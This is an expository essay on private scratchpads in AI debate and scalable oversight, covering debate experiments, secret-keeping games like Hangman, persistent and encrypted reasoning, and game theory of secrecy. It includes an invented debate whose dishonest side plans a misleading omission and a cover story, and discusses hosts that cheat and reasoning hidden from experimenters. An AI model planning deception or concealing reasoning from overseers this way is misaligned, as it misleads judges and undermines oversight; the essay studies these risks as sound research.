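# Private reasoning in AI debates and other contests between models

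## Debates, judges and scratchpads

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for rival answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. On each turn, a debater usually writes first in a scratchpad, where it works out what to say, and then writes its argument. The judge and the opponent read only the argument, though researchers may keep a log of the scratchpad.

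Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Language models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes it towards outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that once they can't, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

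### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that a second model supply the criticism the human rater cannot. Both models see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Each model tries to maximise its chance of winning. The hope is that a person can recognise a flaw they would never have found themselves once a debater points it out. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

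The paper gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so he seems to be winning. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both players are strong, each has chosen the best branch available at every step. A short debate could therefore stand in for an argument too long for anyone to read.

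Irving and colleagues make the idea more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P, which it computes directly as H(q). If one model supplies a proof x for the judge to check, the judge can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that H accepts some opening statement x whatever the reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

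For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a count the judge can't check. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about a thousand splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

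Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. Their proposal for real judges depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). The claim may not always hold. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the main theoretical obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute.

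### How a debate runs, and who wants what

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments instead assign the sides so that one debater always defends a wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues themselves did in a small trial with images of digits. The debater assigned the correct answer is called the honest debater and the other the dishonest debater, regardless of what either model believes.

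Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a debate format that several groups have since borrowed. The questions are about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Only the debaters can read the story, which is an easy way to make them "stronger" than the judge when the underlying models are about equally able. In each of three rounds, the debaters write up to 150 words each at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They may quote the story, and a tool marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly and unverified if it does not. After the third round, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

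Other groups have varied the debate setup. Michael and colleagues let debaters take turns after simultaneous openings, and let a human judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding and logic questions with no text hidden from the judge, so the debaters' advantage has to come from skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who review the field in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report mixed results on judge accuracy (the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer).

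Between the debaters the contest is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both a solver and a critic of the solver's answer. They sampled a judge model eight times, paid the solver r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and paid the critic 1 − r. A six-to-two vote pays 0.75 and 0.25. (Strictly this is constant-sum, since the payments add up to one, but that makes no difference to how anyone should play.)

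The judge instead wants to be right, and Michael and colleagues built this into their scoring. A debater scores log₂ p, where p is the probability that the judge finally puts on that debater's answer. The judge scores log₂ p* − 0.05t, where p* is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. If the judge stops at 80 per cent on the correct answer, the honest debater gets −0.32 and the dishonest debater −2.32. Whatever raises one debater's score lowers the other's, though the two scores do not add up to a constant. Apart from the penalty for length, the judge's score is identical to the honest debater's. So the judge has an ally in every such debate but doesn't know which debater it is.

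Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. In most versions the judge may question this consultant, but nobody rebuts it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one unreliable expert facing a rater who cannot check the expert's work. Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that this baseline is arguably too easy to beat, because a real assistant would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also report open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have given.

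Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers and the judge reads both, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. Comparing this with debate isolates the effect of refutation. The comparison also bears on secrecy, because a consultant can hide a plan only from the judge, while a debater also has an opponent who would want to know it.

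### Scratchpads

The scratchpad began as an aid to calculation. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and found large improvements on tasks such as long addition and working out what a computer program would do. A model that has to answer in one pass has nowhere to write down the digits it carries. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory and distinguishes it from chain of thought, in which intermediate values appear in sequence but the model does not explicitly manage them. Debate researchers mostly ignore this distinction, so "scratchpad" can refer to either.

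At first, models wrote scratchpad text only when a prompt or special training called for it. Khan and colleagues prompted their debaters to consider what background the judge would need, plan the argument step by step and select the best quotations before writing an opening argument. In the second round, debaters first had to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's case. Khan and colleagues also told them in the prompt that the judge would see only the argument.

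Developers then trained models to reason before they reply without being asked. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded long reasoning when it led to correct answers. Reasoning by default is now a product setting. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ships with reasoning on and the lighter Flash-Lite with reasoning off.

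In the 2026 training experiment of Kenton and colleagues, debaters must write in a scratchpad. A debater that omits it or gets its format wrong receives −1 in place of its whole reward. The judge and the other player see only the visible response. No term in the reward depends directly on the scratchpad's content, which affects the score only through the argument the debater then makes.

Reasoning can be kept private for practical rather than strategic reasons. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debate questions of cause and effect with no judge. Each model passes its opponent only a short rationale and an answer, because the full reasoning is long and contains many discarded ideas. The experimenters saved the full text to read later.

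### A debate with its scratchpads open

In this invented example, the debate is about a short story in which a lighthouse keeper named Quill leaves the lamp dark one winter night. The question is why. The correct answer is that Quill wanted to stop smugglers from finding the channel, and the wrong answer is that the oil had run out. Early in the story, Quill counts four full cans of oil, and a letter warns that smugglers steer by the lamp. Later, an inspector demands an explanation, and Quill lies. The judge has not read the story. Here is the opening round.

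| | Honest debater ("to stop the smugglers") | Dishonest debater ("the oil had run out") |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | Quill lies to the inspector and the other side will surely quote the lie. Get the four cans in first, and say Quill counts them that same evening. Weak point: Quill never states a motive, the letter only implies it. Don't raise that unless the judge does. | The cans sink my answer, but the judge can't see that page. Quill's line to the inspector is word for word, so it will pass the quote check. Leave out who Quill is talking to. If the cans come up, say they held paraffin for the stove. |
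| Public speech | Quill had plenty of oil. That very evening Quill "counted four cans, all full, and shut the cellar door". A letter had just warned that smugglers steered by the lamp. Quill left it dark to keep them out. | The keeper explains it plainly: "There was not a drop of oil in the house." No oil, no light. The smugglers are speculation. Nobody in the story says the lamp went dark on their account. |

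The dishonest debater's quotation is genuine, so it will pass the quote checker. The speech misleads by what it leaves out, and the scratchpad shows that the omission is deliberate. The argument counts as misleading here because the debater chose it to move the judge towards a conclusion that the debater has reason to think false. But the honest debater has also decided not to mention a weakness in its own case.

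The judge in this debate sees neither the story nor the debaters' scratchpads. The story is private information that both debaters have. The scratchpads contain private reasoning about the story, and each debater sees only its own. A protocol could show the judge either the story or the scratchpads without the other.

### Who reads the scratchpad, and when

A protocol's visibility rule determines who reads the scratchpads, and there are four possibilities. The right-hand column assumes that the debaters write exactly what they wrote above. This assumption is generous, because a debater that expects its scratchpad to be read may well write something else.

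| Visibility rule | Effect on the lighthouse debate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge has only the speeches and the verified quotations. Both plans stay private. |
| Judge | The judge learns that the cans sink the wrong answer, and also that the honest debater can quote no stated motive. |
| Opponent | The honest debater can attack the paraffin story before the judge hears it. The dishonest debater can press harder on the missing motive. |
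| Both | The judge and the opponent learn all of this, and neither debater has anywhere to plan unread. |

Khan and colleagues used the "nobody" rule, and so did Kenton and colleagues in both of their experiments. Something closer to the "opponent" rule appears in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the experiments in their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In those experiments, a critic reasons about whether to agree with a proposed solution, and for the rest of the debate both debaters can see why it took its side. The critic is free to agree, however, so secrecy matters less for its reasoning than for the plan of a debater who must win from an assigned side.

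When to open the scratchpads is a separate choice. A judge who reads them before the verdict can use them to decide the case. Reading them afterwards cannot affect that verdict, but it still lets researchers study what happened, or lets a protocol penalise a debater who planned to deceive. Opening the scratchpads in only a sample of debates, say one in twenty, takes less work. If the debaters know about the sampling and cannot predict it, each has some reason to write as though somebody will look. An opponent needs to see the scratchpads before the last speech to answer any plan they reveal.

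This raises three questions. What does a debater gain from reasoning in private? Do real models use private reasoning to plan misleading arguments, as the invented one does, or mostly to get their facts in order? And who, if anyone, should read it? The last question is harder than the lighthouse example suggests, because the two scratchpads there are unusually candid. Real scratchpads vary in faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the model's output, and a judge who reads an unfaithful one may just be reading more of the debater's advocacy.

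## What a private scratchpad gives an agent

In the lighthouse example, the dishonest debater uses its scratchpad to work out that the full cans contradict its answer and to save a reply about paraffin for later. The scratchpad also keeps these thoughts hidden from the judge and the opponent. Both thoughts concern a story the judge has never read. "Hidden reasoning" can mean any of these things, and a protocol can remove one and leave the rest.

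Scratchpads were first used to give models extra computation, for example to do long addition. A private scratchpad can also give a debater memory, which carries information from one turn to the next, and secrets, which are things it has worked out or decided that the other participants don't know. A debater would have its private information about the world, such as the text of the story, even without a scratchpad.

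| | Everyone reads the scratchpad | The system deletes the scratchpad after each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Survives | Survives, because the speech already reflects it |
| Memory across turns | Survives, in the open | Lost, apart from what the debater said aloud |
| A secret | Lost | Lasts for one turn, after which the debater has lost it too |
| Private information about the world | Survives, apart from any facts the scratchpad mentions | Survives, because the debater gets the story again each turn |

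The "survives" for computation in the middle column assumes that a debater with readers writes as usefully as one without, which may be false.

Deleting a debater's private reasoning keeps the other participants from reading it, but it also keeps the debater from rereading it, which makes some tasks impossible.

### A word that nobody wrote down

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies such tasks. In Hangman, a host picks a secret word, a player guesses letters, and the host shows where each letter occurs. A human host can remember the word, but a chat model has to find it in the text that the system feeds it. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why the model can't keep the word anywhere else. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during play. The hardware caches intermediate results,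 but these follow deterministically from the weights and the text so far. Chance enters only through the words the model writes, so if it "settles" on a secret word without writing it anywhere, that choice isn't stored.

Baldelli and colleagues define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies depend only on the public conversation. At turn t, the agent draws its reply yₜ from a distribution π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the user's message and Hₜ₋₁ is everything the two sides said before it. In a private state interactive task, the agent must choose a secret s from a set D at the start, then answer every message according to a fixed rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, s is a word from the dictionary D, and R determines which blanks to fill in.

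They want the agent to have two properties. Hidden-state consistency means that every reply obeys the rule for one fixed secret. Public underdetermination means that the transcript stays compatible with at least one other secret until the rules of the game determine the secret. By their theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both.

The proof needs only a dictionary of two words, "cat" and "cot". The player guesses T, and the agent, as host, shows two blanks followed by a T, which fits both words. The player then guesses A. The agent must fill in the A if the word is "cat" and reply that there is no A if it is "cot". But the agent gets the same history and new message in both cases, so it draws its reply from the same distribution. If it fills in the A with probability p, it is right with probability p when the word is "cat" and at most 1 − p when the word is "cot". Consistency requires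 both probabilities to be 1, which is impossible. Tossing a coin makes the agent wrong half the time in each case. The agent could write "my word is cat" in the chat and check it later, but then the transcript would reveal the word.

The theorem as stated fails for an agent that always plays "cat". The word is part of the agent's fixed policy, so its replies depend only on the public conversation. Those replies always obey the rule for "cat", and after the guess of T, the transcript is still compatible with "cot". This agent is therefore public-only and has both properties, which the theorem rules out.

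The always-"cat" agent is excluded by a premise about free choice that the proof uses but the definitions leave implicit. The proof compares a world where the secret is "cat" with one where it is "cot" and the history is the same. For this agent, the second world never occurs. The theorem needs at least two secrets to be possible for the agent after the same history, and it needs the agent to answer correctly whichever one it picked, as if somebody had drawn the word from a hat and whispered it to the host once, before play. With that premise added, the theorem holds, because a public-only agent cannot keep to a choice that neither the record nor its own fixed habits determine.

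Some models do have such habits. When Baldelli and colleagues asked their models to reveal their words, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B kept answering "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python". A strong enough habit can substitute for memory, but it makes a poor secret because anyone who has played the model before can guess the word, even if the transcript is consistent with many others. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, notes that a model could instead record its choice in the visible dialogue in an encoded form. That works only against readers who can't decode it.

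### Consistent without being committed

A host can also avoid contradicting itself without ever having a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag show this with Bulls-and-Cows, in which the host picks one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digit and scores each guess by how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. At each turn, a host with no number can list every number that fits its past answers, pick one at random, answer as if that were the number, and then forget it. In 300 simulated games, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both this host and an honest one. No one could use these results to tell the two hosts apart, although the first has no number until its answers leave only one.

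Such a host can also cheat. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated one that always gives the answer that keeps the most numbers in play. Its answers never contradict each other, and it lengthens the average game to 8.37 guesses. Their remedy is to have a server pick the number, keep it hidden from the model, and publish a hash before the first guess. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the number and some random padding. It doesn't reveal the number, but it lets the player check at the end that the number wasn't changed.

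In practice, models are bad at improvising consistently, because they have to reconcile every reply with everything they have already said. A simulated host that takes its earlier answers into account on 95 per cent of turns still contradicts itself in 12 per cent of games. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice. It contradicted itself in all five, with the first contradiction coming between turns four and seven. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when they guessed 73685, it said that only two digits were right. The sample is small, from one account on one day, but the transcripts are public and anyone can check the contradictions with arithmetic.

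### The forked game

To test whether a host has a fixed secret, Baldelli and colleagues fork the conversation. They play four turns and then copy the dialogue into separate branches. In one branch they ask the host to reveal its word. In each of the others they ask whether the word is a particular candidate, yes or no. There are five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them are meant to fit the answers so far. The host passes if it says yes to the word it revealed and no to the other four. It fails if it has already let the word slip in public. (Cross-examination of debaters also forks a dialogue, for a different purpose.)

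They ran the test on Hangman and on a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a medical trainee asks about symptoms. The models were GPT-OSS in two sizes and Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes. Each played with several kinds of memory:

- With no memory, the model sees only the public conversation, and the system discards its reasoning after every turn.
- Retrieval memory comes from four existing products that store and look up facts from past conversation.
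- Full private reasoning keeps everything the model wrote in its earlier reasoning.
- Private notes are a short text of goals, facts and current thoughts that only the model sees. In the "autonomous" version the model decides when to edit the notes. In the "workflow" version a separate step updates them after every reply.

The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each host passed. For the two kinds of notes, it shows the variant that rewrites the whole text at each update.

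| | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis: GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Retrieval memory (range of four) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 | 0–4 | 2–50 | 8–20 | 6–28 |
| Full private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Notes, autonomous | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
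| Notes, workflow | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In Hangman, the hosts almost always fail without lasting private text and usually pass with it. Retrieval memory doesn't help, because it stores what people said in public. One product recorded that the user "wants to guess letter 'h'" but had no record of any secret word. Moving the fork to turn two, six or eight made little difference for GPT-OSS 120B, the model used in that test.

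The results are less clear in the diagnosis game. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval memory performs no better than no memory, but GPT-OSS 120B passed half its diagnosis games with one of the retrieval products, compared with 26 per cent without it. This may be partly because the model habitually favoured sarcoidosis as its hidden condition. Qwen3 32B failed whatever memory it had. It tended to name the condition in public, so keeping it in private notes didn't help.

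Lasting memory also has to contain the right information. On diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B did much better with short notes than with its full reasoning, which was about ten times as long. The autonomous hosts had the same notes available but often did worse than the workflow hosts, which always updated their notes in a separate step.

Hosts without memory rarely admitted the problem. In a separate demonstration in November 2025, the reasoning summary of Google's Gemini 3 showed it choosing GALAXY. Asked on the next turn whether the word had an A, it reasoned as if the word were JUNGLE and answered no. The answer was wrong for GALAXY, but it wasn't a lie about that word because the model no longer had it in memory. *Lying to Win* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in a forked game of 20 Questions by requiring the model to write its chosen object in a separate field on every turn. If the model then denies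 that object, the researchers can compare the denial with the record.

### Whether reasoning lasts is now a setting

Some models now keep their reasoning between turns by default, so Baldelli and colleagues' January 2026 statement that standard chat interfaces discard it no longer holds in general. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.6 models see their reasoning from earlier turns by default, but its earlier models don't. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards keep earlier reasoning by default, and the system strips it for older models. Developers can override either company's default on supported models.

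Developers can keep a model's reasoning between turns without being able to read it. OpenAI does not return the raw text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers receive the reasoning as encrypted blocks and send them back with each new message so that the model can use them. A debater built this way has a memory that is hidden even from the people running the experiment. Researchers who want to log a debater's plans need to ask for a scratchpad in the ordinary output, as most of the debate experiments described so far do.

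The default may not matter much in debate experiments, because many use a fresh prompt for every speech. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues prompted debaters each round with the rules, each debater's assigned position and the transcript so far. This suggests that a debater would see its own earlier speeches but not its earlier thinking.

### Keeping up a cover story

Suppose the system deletes each scratchpad in the lighthouse debate. In round two, the honest debater brings up the four cans. The dishonest debater receives the story, its assigned answer and the speeches again, but its note about paraffin is gone, so it has to come up with an explanation again. It might say that the cans held paraffin, or that Quill had sold the oil by then. Either explanation works if it doesn't contradict the debater's earlier speeches. Once the debater has said "paraffin" in a speech, the cover story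 is in the public record, and the debater can reread it in round three.

So deleting the scratchpad after each turn stops a debater from preparing a lie for a later turn, though it can still lie and stick to a lie it has already told. With a lasting scratchpad, a debater that plans to say "paraffin for the stove" in round two can take care not to mention a coal stove in round one. Without one, it may well mention the coal stove and then need a different excuse. To keep its story straight, it must rebuild the story each turn from what the judge and opponent have also read.

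The Hangman theorem doesn't apply directly, though, because a debater isn't a public-only agent. Its prompt always includes the story and its assigned side. If the story and the model's habits lead it to the paraffin excuse once, they probably will again, much as the always-"cat" agent reaches "cat" every time. But it can't recover an arbitrary detail that nothing in the prompt determines, such as who delivered the paraffin. A liar needs more such details than an honest debater, which can look up the facts in the story each round. Deletion should therefore hurt the dishonest side more. This is an inference from Hangman, since Baldelli and colleagues tested game hosts, not debaters.

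But the cheating host in Bulls-and-Cows does better by never settling on a number. A dishonest debater with no fixed cover story could wait to see what the honest debater quotes, then pick whichever excuse still fits. Deleting its scratchpad wouldn't hurt this debater. But the debater would have to check each excuse against the whole debate, and ChatGPT Voice failed at this kind of check with five digits. I expect this strategy to work better for vague claims than for specific ones, and better for stronger models.

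### Kinds of gap between debater and judge

Experimenters most often put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text from it, as Khan and colleagues did. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls this information-asymmetric debate. Experimenters can also pair strong debaters with a weaker judge model, let only the debaters reason at length, or give the debaters a tool. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters, but not the judge, a calculator for school mathematics problems.

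Some subjects allow hardly any gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, and concedes that the debaters knew little that the judge didn't.

Closing these gaps takes different kinds of help. A judge who lacks a text needs the right quotation and may understand it easily, while a judge who is worse at mathematics has all the facts but needs an argument in steps small enough to follow. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues reflect this difference. When the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge model answered more accurately after a debate than alone. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse with debate than alone.

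When the judge can't see the text, part of the benefit may have little to do with debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who reads a debate full of quotations has more information than one answering alone. Any protocol that passed on some of the text might help. Every judge in the 2024 study did best when it read the article itself.

Even findings about the debate format can depend on the gap between debater and judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, an extra rebuttal raised validation accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without one. Preliminary tests with the normal judge had found no advantage from the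 extra turn. The type of judge may matter as well as its strength. Carro and colleagues kept the debater constant and varied the judge, and found that debate led human judges, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments.

The same caution applies to experiments that open the scratchpads to the judge. In the lighthouse debate, a judge who reads the dishonest debater's scratchpad learns about the cans, a fact from a page the judge can't see. In a mathematics debate with nothing hidden, the judge sees only more working, which helps a judge who can follow it. Open scratchpads might therefore help judges on hidden-text questions just because they reveal hidden facts, and not help on questions where the debaters' only advantage is skill.

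## When secrecy pays in a contest

The dishonest debater in the lighthouse debate keeps its paraffin excuse private so that the honest debater can't prepare an answer. How much this secrecy helps depends on the rules of the contest. In some games a player loses badly if its opponent sees its plan, while in others revealing the plan does no harm.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which a player loses if the opponent can see their plan. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show the pennies at the same time. Even wins both pennies if they match, and Odd wins both if they don't. Like a contest between two debaters, the game is zero-sum.

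If Odd sees Even's penny first, Odd plays the opposite side and wins every round. Neither side is better for Even, but Even can toss the penny to choose one at random. Game theorists call choosing between moves at random, with set probabilities, a mixed strategy. If the result stays hidden until Odd has played, tossing gives Even a half chance of winning whichever side Odd plays. If both players toss, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

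Even loses nothing by telling Odd in advance that it will toss the penny. It is harmed only if Odd sees how the penny landed. Similarly, information that dishonest debaters tend to invent other contents for oil cans is useful to an honest debater, but much less useful than reading "say they held paraffin for the stove" in its opponent's private reasoning.

Secrecy has no value between perfect players of chess or Go. They move in turn and see every move, and any finite zero-sum game like this, with no element of chance, has a best strategy that needs no randomness. A player could publish that strategy, with a reply to every possible move, and still do as well as the game allows. Real chess players hide their preparation because nobody plays perfectly, and the same probably goes for models. Irving and colleagues note that limiting a model's capacity can make a game of perfect information act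 like one of imperfect information.

Debates can resemble either game. Debaters who take turns hear each argument before they have to answer it, while those who write at the same time have to guess what their opponent is about to write.

### Two false stories

Suppose the dishonest debater can explain away the full cans by saying either that they held paraffin or that Quill sold the oil before dark. It will tell one of these stories in the last round, when both debaters write at once, and the honest debater has room to rebut only one. The table gives invented numbers for the dishonest debater's chance of winning.

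| | Honest debater rebuts "paraffin" | Honest debater rebuts "sold" |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater says "paraffin" | 20% | 70% |
| Dishonest debater says "sold" | 70% | 20% |

This is matching pennies with different stakes. Let p be the probability that the dishonest debater says "paraffin". It wins with probability 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.5p against the paraffin rebuttal, and 0.2 + 0.5p against the rebuttal about the sale. If p is above one half, the honest debater can hold it below 45 per cent by preparing for paraffin, and if p is below one half, by preparing for the sale. If p is exactly one half, the dishonest debater wins 45 per cent of the time whatever the honest debater does, so it should choose its argument by a coin toss. By the same reasoning, the honest debater should choose its rebuttal the same way.

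Now let one debater see what the other has planned, when the other can no longer change it.

| Who sees what | Dishonest debater wins | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both plans stay private | 45% | 55% |
| The honest debater sees the false story | 20% | 80% |
| The dishonest debater sees the rebuttal | 70% | 30% |

An honest debater has as much reason as a dishonest one to keep its preparation private. If the dishonest debater sees the honest one's preparation, the judge does worse than chance. Disclosure between the debaters helps the judge only when it favours the honest side.

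A protocol can't arrange this by opening only the dishonest debater's scratchpad, because if anyone knew which debater was dishonest, there would be no need for a debate. Opening one scratchpad at random doesn't help here, because the liar wins 20 per cent of debates when its own is opened and 70 per cent when its opponent's is, which averages to the original 45. If the protocol opens both, the result depends on who can still change plans. The liar wins 20 per cent if only its opponent can switch and 70 per cent if only the liar can. If both can switch, each must again guess what the other will do.

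The symmetry comes from the invented numbers, and real debates may not have it. If the honest debater has room for both rebuttals, it has nothing to conceal, and the liar wins 20 per cent of the time under any visibility rule. A surprise also does less harm to a debater who will get another turn, since the false story becomes public as soon as the liar tells it. Secrecy about a story matters most in the last round, when nobody can reply.

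The coin toss is also best only when the two stories are equally good. Suppose that "sold" wins only 60 per cent of the time when the honest debater fails to rebut it, and the other numbers stay the same. The liar should then tell the stronger story, "paraffin", four times in nine, which is less often than the weaker one. The honest debater prepares for "paraffin" five times in nine, and the liar wins about 42 per cent of the time. A liar that always told the stronger story would soon face the right rebuttal every time and win only 20 per cent.

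Language models may find this kind of unpredictability hard. If a debater has a habit like the Hangman host's repeated choice of "planet", its opponent can guess its plan without reading its scratchpad. When both debaters are copies of one model, as they often are in debate experiments, the honest one could predict the other's story by working out what it would say if it had to lie.

All these figures hold the judge fixed. A judge who read the plans would also have to decide whether to believe them. Economists study this problem as cheap talk (claims that the speaker loses nothing by making) and verifiable disclosure (claims that the listener can check).

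### More information in a zero-sum game

In the two-story example, seeing the other side's plan never hurt the debater who saw it. This is a case of a general result, which Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022) state precisely in *Value-based distance between information structures*.

A random draw from a known distribution u determines the state of the world k, a signal c that player 1 receives, and a signal d that player 2 receives. The players then choose actions i and j at the same time. Player 1 receives a payoff g(k, i, j), and player 2 loses the same amount. The value of the game, val(u, g), is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee, which is also the lowest average payoff that player 2 can hold player 1 to.

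A garbling is a random change to a signal that depends only on the signal itself. If q.u is the situation u with player 1's signal garbled and everything else the same, then val(u, g) ≥ val(q.u, g) for every payoff function g. This is because player 1 can always garble the original signal itself and then play as if it had received the garbled version. Player 2's options are the same in both situations, so player 1 can still guarantee whatever it could with the garbled signal.

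The full result compares any two situations u and v. Player 1 does at least as well under u in every zero-sum game exactly when there are garblings for which q₁.u = v.q₂, where v.q₂ means that player 2's signal under v is the garbled one. One direction takes a single line:

val(u, g) ≥ val(q₁.u, g) = val(v.q₂, g) ≥ val(v, g).

The last step holds because garbling player 2's signal cannot hurt player 1. The other direction is harder to prove. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, credit the finite version to Pęski and extend it to a broad class of games with infinitely many signals and actions.

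These signals are about facts settled before play, whereas a scratchpad may reveal a choice, but the smudging argument still applies. A debater who sees the false story can pick a different rebuttal for each story, or ignore what it saw and pick as before, so it has lost no options. Suppose the dishonest debater's scratchpad names the story it will tell with probability a, between one half and one. An honest debater who relies on the scratchpad limits the liar's chance of winning to 0.7 − 0.5a. That is 20 per cent if the scratchpad is always right, 30 per cent if it is right four times in five, and 45 per cent if it is right half the time, which is no better than having no scratchpad.

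The guarantee applies to players who understand what they are reading and can ignore it. If the liar always writes "paraffin" and then says "sold", a trusting opponent prepares for the wrong story and loses 70 per cent of the time. A language model may be less able than an ideal player to ignore text in its prompt.

The result also doesn't settle what happens when both sides learn more. Each gains from its own information and loses from the other's, and either effect can be larger. *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* (Gossner and Mertens, 2020) shows that two ways of informing the players give the same value in every zero-sum game only if they are informationally equivalent. So a visibility rule that changes what the debaters know will change the outcome of some contest, though not necessarily the one they are in.

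### Games in which knowing more hurts

The smudging argument fails outside zero-sum games, because the players are no longer simply trying to minimize each other's payoffs. In these games, one player's knowledge can change what the other does and leave both worse off.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell an example with a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each receives $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither knows the colour, player 2 always names the other colour, and each receives $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each receives $2.

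If only player 1 looks at the card, the result depends on whether player 2 knows about it. If player 2 knows, player 2 copies player 1's guess and they get $2 each, so looking costs player 1 a dollar. If player 1 looks in secret, player 2 names the other colour as usual and player 1 collects the full $6. Player 1 lost money in the first case because player 2 knew about the look and responded to it, and because the total payout isn't fixed.

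Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the familiar examples of such cases compare the equilibria of two different games. Neyman embeds both situations in one larger game and shows that a player can't be worse off there if only that player's information improves. The correction is useful, but a protocol designer usually does have to choose between two different games, because everyone knows the visibility rule.

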